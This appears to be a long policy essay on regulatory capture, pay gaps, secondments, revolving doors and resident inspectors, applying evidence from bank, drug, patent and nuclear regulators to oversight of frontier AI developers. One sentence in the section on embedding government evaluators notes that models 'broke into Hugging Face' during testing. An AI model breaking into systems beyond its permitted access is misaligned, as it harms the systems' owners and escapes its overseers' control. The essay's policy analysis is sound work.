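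Both supervisors used the same scale, called CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The main analysis included 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010, leaving out banks whose previous rating was 3 or worse, because those banks did not take part in the rotation. In simplified form, the model was:

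rating = bank effect + quarter effect + *β* × federal + error

The bank effect controls for lasting differences between banks, and the quarter effect controls for changes in the economy. "Federal" is 1 for a federal examination and 0 for a state one, so *β* is the average difference between federal and state ratings of the same bank.

The estimate of *β* was 0.095, so federal ratings were about a tenth of a point worse on a five-point scale. A bank's rating seldom changes, so this difference was about a third of the typical variation (the standard deviation) in one bank's ratings over time. The difference was largest for management, at 0.119, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and state supervisors 38%. Agarwal and colleagues describe federal downgrades as almost twice as frequent, but the ratio is closer to 1.6. State supervisors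 made 55% of the upgrades, which undid some of the federal strictness.

Several results suggest that the states were too lenient, rather than the federal examiners too harsh. Banks did not lend less after a federal examination. States with a larger gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of their bailout money from the financial crisis. Banks whose past gap was one standard deviation larger were 40% more likely to become "problem banks" later. This last result is weaker evidence, because a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, so strict supervisors help to produce this outcome through the ratings they give. Agarwal and colleagues controlled for past ratings and did not claim to have proved causation.

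They then tested three explanations for the gap, using differences between states.

| Explanation | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the local economy | State unemployment and house prices | A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap by about half |
| Lack of resources | Budgets, number of examiners, training, experience | Slightly smaller gap with more training or experience; no link with budget or number of examiners |
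| Corruption or capture | Officials' corruption convictions, integrity rankings, examiners' later jobs in finance | No link with convictions or rankings; smaller gap where more examiners moved into finance |

The state supervisors seem to have been lenient with banks mainly to protect local jobs and lending, especially in hard times. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this is capture only if the banks encouraged it. The finding about examiners' later jobs is the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were lenient to get hired. Agarwal and colleagues interpret it as a sign that states whose examiners found work in finance had better examiners.

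The results on training and experience are statistically weak, but they matter for a non-specialist regulator. Poorly trained examiners were more lenient, rather than making mistakes in both directions, perhaps because they noticed fewer of a bank's problems. An AI regulator without good testers would probably also be too lenient, since it is much easier to overlook a dangerous ability than to imagine one that isn't there.

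The evidence against capture is limited because the researchers could not measure some forms of it. They used state-wide corruption convictions, which are a crude guide to whether bank examiners have improper motives, and had no measure of whether examiners admired local bankers or relied on their explanations. State supervisors, who collect fees in proportion to a bank's size, were also especially lenient towards large banks. The fees might explain this leniency, but so might the fact that large banks employ more people and are harder to understand. In the abstract of a 2012 draft, the researchers named capture as a partial explanation for differences between states. In the abstract of the published version (2014), they reported no support for regulators' self-interest as an explanation and wrote that resources matter only "to some extent".

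### Research on AI policy

Researchers studying regulatory capture in AI have no data comparable to the bank ratings. Much of their work documents how companies try to influence policy without showing whether they succeed.

Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers pay attention to, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, more than any other channel of industry influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, the management of information in nine, and the industry's status and its influence on the media in seven each. The interviewer had shown people a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry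 had.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection about capture, but in 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from around the time of three AI summits. Movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% of these groups, respectively. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common, so they settled the final labels by discussion.

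The list of mechanisms is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's test allows. It includes exaggerating what AI can do, breaking existing laws, and governments adopting the industry's framing of an issue. But a company can break copyright law without capturing the copyright regulator, and a minister who talks about competitiveness may sincerely believe in it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show any effect on regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their study is more useful as a list of what to look for than as evidence of capture.

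Tran and colleagues tested information capture more directly, using 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers found little support for treating public comments alone as a means of information capture.

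That is reassuring about public comments, but a company can also influence a regulator privately, for example by presenting unpublished test results at a meeting. The comparison also holds length constant, although volume was part of what worried Wagner. Many of the consultations have not led to any regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not trace what the comments achieved. Even when an agency responds to a comment, the comment may not have changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

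To repeat the bank study with AI regulators, researchers would need two authorities to rate the same models on the same scale. If their ratings differed by the same fraction of a standard deviation as the bank supervisors' did, and varied independently otherwise, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.305², or 168, pairs of ratings, where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Five developers that each released four models a year would take more than eight years to release that many models.

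Evidence of capture in AI regulation will therefore probably have to come from documents. Birhane and colleagues cite some about EU technology rules, obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group concluded that years of pressure from companies had reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main AI products. Such documents can show who asked for a change and when, which a count of lobbyists cannot. A sceptic could still argue that the change was sensible, or that officials would have made it anyway.

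## Pay gaps and the recruitment of technical staff

A shortage of skilled staff is much easier to see than regulatory capture. Governments advertise their vacancies and usually publish the salaries, whereas proving capture can take leaked emails.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. Soon afterwards it tried and failed to hire four AI experts. A dozen candidates dropped out over pay and other issues, according to a 2024 Reuters story that Fox News carried. "We will come up with something else, but so far we have lost," said Guido Scorza, a member of the authority's board.

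### What governments and companies pay

The US testing centre CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A February job notice, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), offered $121,785 to $197,200 a year for people to evaluate American and foreign models. An earlier vacancy, in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, offered up to $195,200. By the end of September, none of the six teams listed in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was still hiring.

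Top pay at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is almost exactly the American maximum. Most offers for the research posts in its *Control Red Team* notice of September 2026 fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and £145,000 is about $196,000 at the exchange rate of late 2025.

EU salaries are lower. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an autumn 2025 news article in Transformer, reported salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in recent postings, although EU staff pay little tax.

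AI companies pay technical staff far more than the US government does. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to most US government workers, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. The 2025 cap was $195,200, so this means pay of about $390,000 for new PhDs and at least $976,000 for senior researchers. Transformer reports that technical workers at top companies can easily earn seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars.

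| Employer | Technical pay | Staff | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $55,000–$120,000 (2025) | Over 140, including over 40 in the safety unit (2026) | EU citizens |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 (2026) | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) | Nearly all nationalities for many technical posts |
| US centre | $121,785–$197,200 (2026) | Less than a third of the UK institute's (mid-2026) | US citizens |
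| Leading AI companies | About $390,000 for many new PhDs, $976,000 or more for senior researchers | | |

The company figures include shares, which may end up worth much more or much less than expected. The public figures leave out pensions, which narrow the gap a little. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to an employee's pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top level.

If top salaries are similar in London and Washington, the difference in staff must come mostly from budgets. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one because it also counts a temporary loan that brings the American total to about $15 million.

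The AI Office has had funding for more staff than it has been able to recruit. In May 2024 the Commission expected the office to start work that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). It had just over 125 by autumn 2025 and passed 140 only in 2026, when Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave that figure in a parliamentary reply, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

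Many of the AI Office's staff do not work on enforcement, since the office also promotes AI research and innovation. When its powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, its two enforcement units had 71 people in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, but its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows that these include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and that all depend on budgets not yet agreed.

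### The rules behind the gap

Civil services tie pay to grade so that people who do similar work earn similar amounts and ministers cannot favour their friends. This works badly when a skill suddenly becomes worth several times more outside government. NIST already has its own pay system, which it advertises as flexible, yet the highest salary in its notice, $195,200, equals the top step of the ordinary federal scale in Washington.

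The grading system also fits the work poorly. NIST recruits its AI research scientists as "IT specialists". For one such post, applicants must show competence in customer service and submit a CV of no more than two pages. A degree does not count towards the minimum qualifications, so a new PhD would have to qualify through a year of specialised research experience.

Politicians could raise the pay ceilings, but voters dislike highly paid officials. In *Britain badly needs a godfather of AI regulation*, a 2023 opinion piece in the newspaper City AM, O'Sullivan noted that the UK Treasury had advertised for a head of cyber security at £57,000, when the national average for the job was £114,000. O'Sullivan added that more than 400 National Health Service managers earned above £150,000, so the British public sector can evidently pay well when it chooses to.

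Regulators that hire slowly lose candidates who might have accepted the salary. Applications to the AI Office take several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Under the 2026 call, a candidate registers in one database, fills in a form for a second, and may then have to sit a multiple-choice test. Passing the test does not guarantee a job offer.

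Nationality rules shrink the pool further. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance its hires across the 27 member states. Many qualified Europeans have already moved to the United States, or prefer London or Paris to Brussels. The US centre requires staff to be American citizens and to work in person. AISI can consider applicants of any nationality, though it strongly prefers people eligible for counter-terrorism clearance. Such rules are meant to protect the classified information and valuable company secrets that evaluators may handle, but they exclude many good machine-learning researchers regardless of salary.

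### Ways round the ceiling

AISI's highest advertised salary consists of an ordinary base of £74,605 plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay without changing the civil service grade.

Congress went further for American financial regulators. In 1989, after the savings-and-loan crisis, it let the federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, and in 2002 it gave the Securities and Exchange Commission similar freedom. These agencies have to keep their pay roughly in line with one another's, but not with that of the banks, which pay more. IFP, a think tank that wants the US centre to grow, suggests that the centre use existing exemptions for senior scientists to pay team leaders above the normal cap. FAS instead proposes a national AI laboratory, set up as a federally funded research centre. Contractors run such centres, so their researchers are not civil servants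 and the pay cap does not apply to them.

Fixed-term posts make hiring quicker but do not necessarily raise pay. NIST has "direct-hire" authority for AI jobs because of a "severe shortage of candidates". This lets it skip the usual ranking of applicants, and it can extend these appointments to four years. The AI Office offers one-year contracts, renewable up to a total of six years. Short terms suit a field where skills go out of date, but evaluators will soon need another job, quite possibly at a developer. Short terms can also make a post unattractive. NIST may dismiss a new employee after a one-year trial unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest".

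Borrowed staff are another option, with their own conflicts of interest.

### How many specialists $10 million buys

IFP estimates that a technical employee on $195,200 costs the US centre about $350,000 a year, once benefits, offices and other overheads are included. The overheads are therefore $154,800 per person. If they stay the same when pay rises, $10 million a year buys the following:

| Pay per specialist | Total cost per specialist | Specialists for $10 million |
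|---|---|---|
| $195,200 (top of the ordinary federal scale) | $350,000 | 28 |
| $390,400 (new PhD at an AI company) | $545,200 | 18 |
| $976,000 (senior company researcher) | $1,130,800 | 8 |

If overheads rose in proportion to pay instead, the last two figures would fall to 14 and 5. All these figures assume that the centre spends money only on staff. IFP would add 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing power, which would reduce the figure of 28 to 24.

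Employing 28 people at the pay of senior company researchers would cost about $32 million a year, about $22 million more than at federal pay. That is a lot for the US centre, but well below the $84 million that IFP thinks the centre needs for all the tasks the Trump administration has given it. IFP compares that larger sum to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. A government willing to defend the salaries could afford company pay for a team of this size, but it could not outbid companies for the few researchers who are offered hundreds of millions.

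### Whether staff and pay change results

The clearest evidence on what happens when a regulator loses examiners comes from American thrifts, savings banks that mainly lend for housing. In 1983 the supervisory office for thrifts in Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left instead of moving. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated this as a natural experiment. Because the thrifts had not caused the move, comparing their later behaviour with that of thrifts under other offices should show the effect of suddenly weaker supervision. The affected thrifts took more risks and were more likely to fail.

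Those states also suffered an oil and property slump later in the decade, and some thrifts would have failed under any supervisor. Risk-taking that began before the slump is therefore better evidence of the effect of supervision than the failures are. Thrift owners also had an unusual incentive to take risks with other people's money, because federal insurance protected their depositors. AI developers have no insured deposits, but they also gain from releasing a model early while other people bear much of the risk.

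This seems to conflict with the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that state bank supervisors with more examiners were no stricter. But they compared states that all had working supervisory departments, whereas the Little Rock office lost most of its experienced people at once. An extra examiner may make a big difference to an office that isn't functioning, but little once it is. The AI Office has 71 people, including lawyers, to cover all general-purpose models, so it may still be small enough for each new hire to matter.

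*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports an experiment on pay, run while the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development workers for poor municipalities. The researchers randomly chose which recruitment sites would advertise 5,000 pesos a month and which 3,750. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and better-paid previous jobs, and these applicants were no less committed to public service. It also raised the share of offers accepted by about 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly a third.

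This is evidence against the common worry that high salaries attract people who care only about money. The experiment measured only who applied and who accepted, so it does not show that the better-paid recruits did better work. It also raised pay by only one-third, whereas an AI company may offer two to five times what a regulator pays. Nobody has run a similar trial with machine-learning researchers.

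For AI testing, the only evidence is a suggestive comparison between AISI and the US centre. Transformer noted in mid-2026 that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its first Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the US centre. AISI has over three times the staff, but it may also have had better access. The US administration had also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so the centre may have found problems that outsiders never heard about.

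### Charging the industry

Regulators can avoid the limits of tight public budgets by charging the companies they regulate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, is funded mainly by fees from those banks. Under its Digital Services Act, the EU charges very large online platforms a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income.

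The best-studied fee scheme is for medicines. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. The fee for a new drug with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. In return, the FDA promises to decide most applications by a deadline. Congress must renew the arrangement every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the industry.

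The FDA used the first fees to hire about 600 people, and review times roughly halved during the 1990s. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues found that staff numbers explained the faster reviews, and that it made no difference to speed whether fees or taxes paid for the staff.

The deadlines may have done harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. The deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a serious new warning on the label. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

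FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result. Carpenter's group corrected the data and defended its conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and another set of co-authors, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications take longer, which could explain part of the pattern. However, the comparison group in the 2008 study also included drugs approved after their deadlines, and those were presumably difficult too.

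Even if the deadlines caused some unsafe approvals, the programme may have saved lives overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took at most 56,000. That comparison would be harder to make for frontier AI, because the feared harms include catastrophes that have never happened.

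An AI regulator could charge developers fees without promising faster reviews in return. If five frontier developers shared IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. Congress could set the amount by law, so that no company could threaten to withhold it, and let the regulator take longer when a test gives a puzzling result. But each developer would provide a fifth of the budget, which the regulator would lose if that developer left the market. The state bank supervisors in Agarwal and colleagues' study, who charged banks according to their size, were especially lenient with large ones.

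Voluntary contributions carry more risk than a compulsory levy because a developer could stop contributing after a harsh report. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST, including by paying for fellowships. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the US centre more money. That is compatible with wanting good oversight, but it is a reason to let Congress decide how the centre is funded.

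### Mission and access against money

Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, argued in 2024 that its experts came "seeking more than a high salary" and wanted to help make AI safe. Its hiring of Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI supports this. The AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google, and Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US centre. AISI can also offer things a university cannot, such as access to several companies' models before release.

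These names show that some excellent people will take a large pay cut, but the number who refused is unknown because nobody publishes a list of those who stayed at a developer. AISI also pays better than most of the civil service, hires faster and has few limits on nationality, so its success can't be credited to its mission alone. The AI Office has an equally serious mission and much stronger legal powers, yet it has struggled to recruit, and at least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025.

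A sense of mission also keeps staff only while they think their work matters. People who accept half the salary to inform the public have less reason to stay if their employer stops publishing. The US centre stopped publishing and has lost staff, though no one has shown that they left for that reason. Keeping such people may depend as much on protecting their independence as on raising their pay.

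Governments can never match what companies pay the most expensive AI researchers, but this matters less than it seems to, because interpreting a developer's evidence takes far fewer rare skills than building a frontier model. Many of the people a regulator needs are security specialists, biologists and investigators, who don't command the salaries of star AI researchers. It is harder to hire people who can design new tests and attack new safeguards. For those few dozen jobs, pay close to a company's would probably be worth the political trouble. A regulator that offers $120,000 for them will have to find very good people who are unusually willing to accept less money.

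## Secondments, resident inspectors and the revolving door

A regulator that cannot afford to hire a specialist permanently may be able to borrow one through a secondment, in which a person works for a public body for a limited time while remaining on another employer's staff. The regulator does not have to match a company's salary or create a permanent post. Borrowed staff also bring recent experience, though the worry is that they will soon return to their employers.

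A regulator can also station its own staff inside a company. These resident inspectors see daily work that doesn't appear in reports, but they may grow close to the people they watch.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | What the person may see | Main conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a company | The company, the regulator or both | The regulator | The regulator's files, minus those on the home company and usually its rivals | Recusal; in the US, a general ban on outside pay for federal work |
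| Secondment from a university | The university, the agency or both | The agency | Whatever the task and any security clearance allow | The same criminal conflict law that covers federal staff |
| Expert panel on call | The regulator, usually by assignment | The panel itself, or the regulator for a set task | What the regulator obtains and passes on | Independence from developers; public declarations of interests |
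| Resident inspector | The regulator, often from industry fees | The regulator | At American nuclear plants, what regular employees can see | Share bans, rotation, limits on later jobs |

### Borrowing from companies and universities

*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes secondment schemes in several governments. The British civil service brings in people from finance companies. Singapore also sends its own officials to work in companies. Canada aims to place 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in its public service.

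An engineer on loan from a frontier developer would know a great deal but could do little of a regulator's central work. An engineer lent by OpenAI, for example, should not judge OpenAI's models. Judging Anthropic's would be nearly as bad, because OpenAI benefits if Anthropic's release is delayed and because the engineer would see Anthropic's secrets. With only about five frontier developers, recusal would exclude the engineer from almost every important case. The engineer could still build testing tools, or teach permanent staff how developers run their evaluations and where the results tend to be misleading.

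American law mostly prevents companies from making such loans anyway. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a proposal from a think tank called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that the IPA excludes for-profit companies, where much of the relevant expertise is. The loans it does allow can last two years at first and up to four in total. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays, so a professor can keep a university salary and pension while working at a testing centre, which avoids part of the pay gap.

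A professor on an IPA posting takes orders from the agency and falls under the federal criminal law on conflicts of interest. That law forbids officials to take part in decisions that would affect their own finances or their employer's. The university still counts as an employer, so the professor could not help award it a testing contract. The law deals less well with looser ties. The professor's laboratory may depend on free computing power from a developer, and its doctoral students may hope to work for that developer. A regulator should ask about these ties before the posting begins, even where the law does not require it.

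LawAI examined two other ways for the US government to bring in outsiders. Agencies can appoint people from companies as experts or consultants, but these appointees are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the government cannot share the cost with the home employer. LawAI found that all three routes routinely take three to six months. Security clearances can take longer, over a year for the most sensitive material, and generally only US citizens can get them.

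Borrowed experts take their knowledge with them when they leave, and better rules would not prevent this. Von Knebel warns that a regulator may become more dependent on outsiders if it borrows expertise without building its own. A sensible agreement would require the secondee to write down their methods and train at least one permanent colleague, who could then spot a poor answer from the next secondee.

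### Experts on call

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts, which the Commission's implementing rules limit to 60 members. Members must be independent of AI developers, take instructions from no one, and publish declarations of their interests. They advise the AI Office on testing methods and on which models pose "systemic risk". The Commission can also appoint members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it pays them for assignments.

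The panel's most unusual power is the "qualified alert". If its members have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can formally warn the AI Office, and the Commission can then use its investigative powers. The experts have no right to enter a company themselves. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to do so. An alert therefore has to start from public evidence or whatever the Commission has already obtained.

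Panels are cheap and quick to set up, and they let the AI Office consult a virologist for three weeks a year without hiring one permanently. But keeping the panel independent of developers excludes some of the best-informed people, since few outsiders have trained a frontier model. The Commission's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI had the opposite problem, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". Von Knebel recounts that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and that it dropped "red lines" against uses such as autonomous weapons to satisfy industry representatives.

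LawAI's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps for emergencies, such as the theft of a frontier model. The government would vet, clear and train specialists in advance and call them up within days. Members would have job protection similar to that of military reservists. They would serve as "special government employees", a category for people who work no more than 130 days in a year. The ban on outside pay for federal work does not apply to this category, so a developer could lawfully keep paying its engineer throughout the crisis.

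That makes the corps affordable, and it may be acceptable for responding to the theft of a model, where the developer and the government want much the same thing. It would be a bad way to decide whether the developer had caused the problem. The corps also depends on companies releasing experts during a crisis, which LawAI notes they may resist because they will need those experts themselves.

### Two predictions about future employers

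Nearly all borrowed staff return to a job elsewhere, and many permanent staff eventually leave for the industry. Economists make two opposing predictions about how this revolving door affects the way officials treat companies.

One theory of the revolving door predicts that officials go easy on companies that might hire them, with the job as a delayed reward. Another predicts that officials are strict, because strictness displays the skill that employers pay for. A law firm that defends companies against regulators, for example, has little use for a former regulator who never won a case. Both theories assume that officials care about their careers, but they differ on whether employers reward leniency or skill.

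David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi tested these ideas on American banking in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They collected the public CVs of roughly 35,000 current and former bank regulators, covering more than two decades, and compared moves between regulatory agencies and private employers with the number of enforcement actions in each state. If banks reward leniency, more regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is weak. But more left when enforcement was intense, although even more people joined the agencies at those times.

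The researchers call the pattern "regulatory schooling". Strict enforcement makes banks want people who understand the rules, and people learn the rules by working for a regulator. The danger is that officials would gain from rules so complicated that only former officials could follow them. The data cover flows of people across whole states, so they cannot show whether individual examiners were lenient with the banks that later hired them.

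*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Cases were tougher on these measures when the lawyers later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC.

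That supports the second prediction, although the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. They also could not assign lawyers to cases at random. If managers gave the strongest cases to the best lawyers, and law firms later hired the best lawyers, the same correlation would appear even if nobody had changed their behaviour to get a job.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite at the US patent office. Examiners there decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave to join the law firms that file applications. The researchers compared how an examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms and how colleagues treated that employer.

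A hypothetical example shows why both comparisons are necessary. Suppose an examiner who later joins firm A grants 75% of A's applications and 66% of everyone else's. The gap might arise because firm A files better applications. But if the examiner's colleagues grant 67% of A's applications and 66% of the others, application quality explains only one percentage point of the gap, and the examiner's excess leniency toward A is (75 − 66) − (67 − 66) = 8 points.

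Patent examiners granted about 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, identified partly by location. It was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents were cited less often, which is a common but imperfect sign of lower quality. This counts against the idea that examiners simply recognised good work from firms they admired.

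### Why the studies disagree

The three jobs reward different behaviour. The SEC lawyers' future employers were mostly law firms, while the defendants were the companies accused of misleading investors. A harsh case hurt the defendant but showed law firms what the lawyer could do. It may also have brought those firms more business, since frightened companies hire more lawyers. In the patent office, the firms asking for favourable decisions were the ones that might later hire the examiner.

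Visibility also matters. Rival firms can judge a trial lawyer's performance because it is public, but hardly anyone except the firm that benefits notices when a patent examiner is generous. Evidence from credit ratings fits this explanation. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that analysts who moved to companies they had rated had inflated those companies' ratings beforehand, but not the ratings of other companies.

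The bank and patent results could therefore both be true of the same agency. Its staff might be tough in general, to look competent, but soft on the one company from which they expect a job offer. Von Knebel also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office, a shift that an average over a whole career would mostly hide.

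Evaluating frontier AI has features of both jobs. There are few developers, every evaluator knows which ones are hiring, and much of the evidence is confidential, as in the patent office. But an evaluator who publicly finds a serious flaw in a famous model gains a reputation that any developer or security company can see. Publishing evaluations under the evaluators' names might therefore make staff stricter, as well as informing the public. The US centre gave up that advantage when it stopped publishing. Nobody has studied the careers of AI evaluators in this way, and there are probably too few evaluators yet to learn much from.

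### Inspectors on site at reactors and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each operating site. The plant must give them an office and the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation rules. It must also keep anyone from announcing an inspector's arrival. The NRC pays the inspectors and recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry. NRC staff may not own shares in the companies the agency regulates.

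To keep inspectors objective, the NRC limits them to seven years at one site (previously five). A longer stay gives an inspector more time to learn what is normal for an old and complicated plant, but also more time to form friendships with its staff. Each move also disrupts the inspector's family, which makes the job harder to fill.

Resident inspectors do not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The acid had been leaking for years while inspectors worked on the site. An NRC task force blamed the company, but it also concluded that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. Resident inspectors need colleagues elsewhere who can recognise the significance of what they notice, such as a rusty deposit.

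Bank supervisors have also worked inside the companies they oversee, with less success. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) relied on interviews with the New York Fed's staff. They described supervisors who deferred to the banks, avoided confrontation and waited for consensus before acting. One said they could see capture within three weeks of starting the job. Some had stopped raising concerns after managers rejected their concerns a few times.

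Rotating inspectors every seven years cannot prevent deference if it can begin within three weeks. Rotation does limit how close the relationship becomes, and a new inspector may question old assumptions. Beim's interviews suggest that a more immediate cause of deference is how managers react to bad news. An inspector will not keep challenging a bank if headquarters takes the bank's side.

The New York Fed hired more specialists after the crisis and placed one of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs in 2011. It fired her seven months later. Segarra said that managers had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and she released secret recordings of their meetings. The Fed denied firing her over the finding, and the courts threw out her lawsuit without deciding what had happened. At the very least, the case shows that an inspector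 can have excellent access and still lose an argument inside the regulator.

The contrast between reactors and banks is only suggestive. The Beim report drew on interviews after a disaster, when people look for failures, and nobody has examined both agencies with the same method. Nuclear inspectors can also check much of what they see, such as whether a valve works, against written technical requirements. Bank supervisors more often judge whether a risk is prudent, and most judgements about frontier AI are closer to those of bank supervisors.

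### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would bring resident inspection to frontier AI. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies release them to customers or use them internally.

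Covering internal deployment is important because a developer may use a powerful model to write code or do research for months before selling it, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. An authority that sees only finished products would intervene too late. The draft would also allow the government to limit how fast a developer's models improve and to require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Nobody could check compliance with the limit or the requirement by questioning a released model, but a resident inspector could see how much research the company has handed to AI systems and whether the people supposed to review it have time to do so.

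Residents would also help the regulator where it is weakest, in knowing what to ask for. A resident who attends a safety meeting may learn that a test exists, that it gave a worrying result, and that the team changed the settings and ran it again. A formal demand for "all final test results" might miss the first run.

How well this works would depend on access. Anthropic has pledged to give independent private evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) argues that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November fall short of that promise. A statute could require such access by copying the nuclear rule, including its ban on announcing that an inspector is coming. At a software company, equivalent access would have to cover internal messages, code and records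 of training runs as well as the building.

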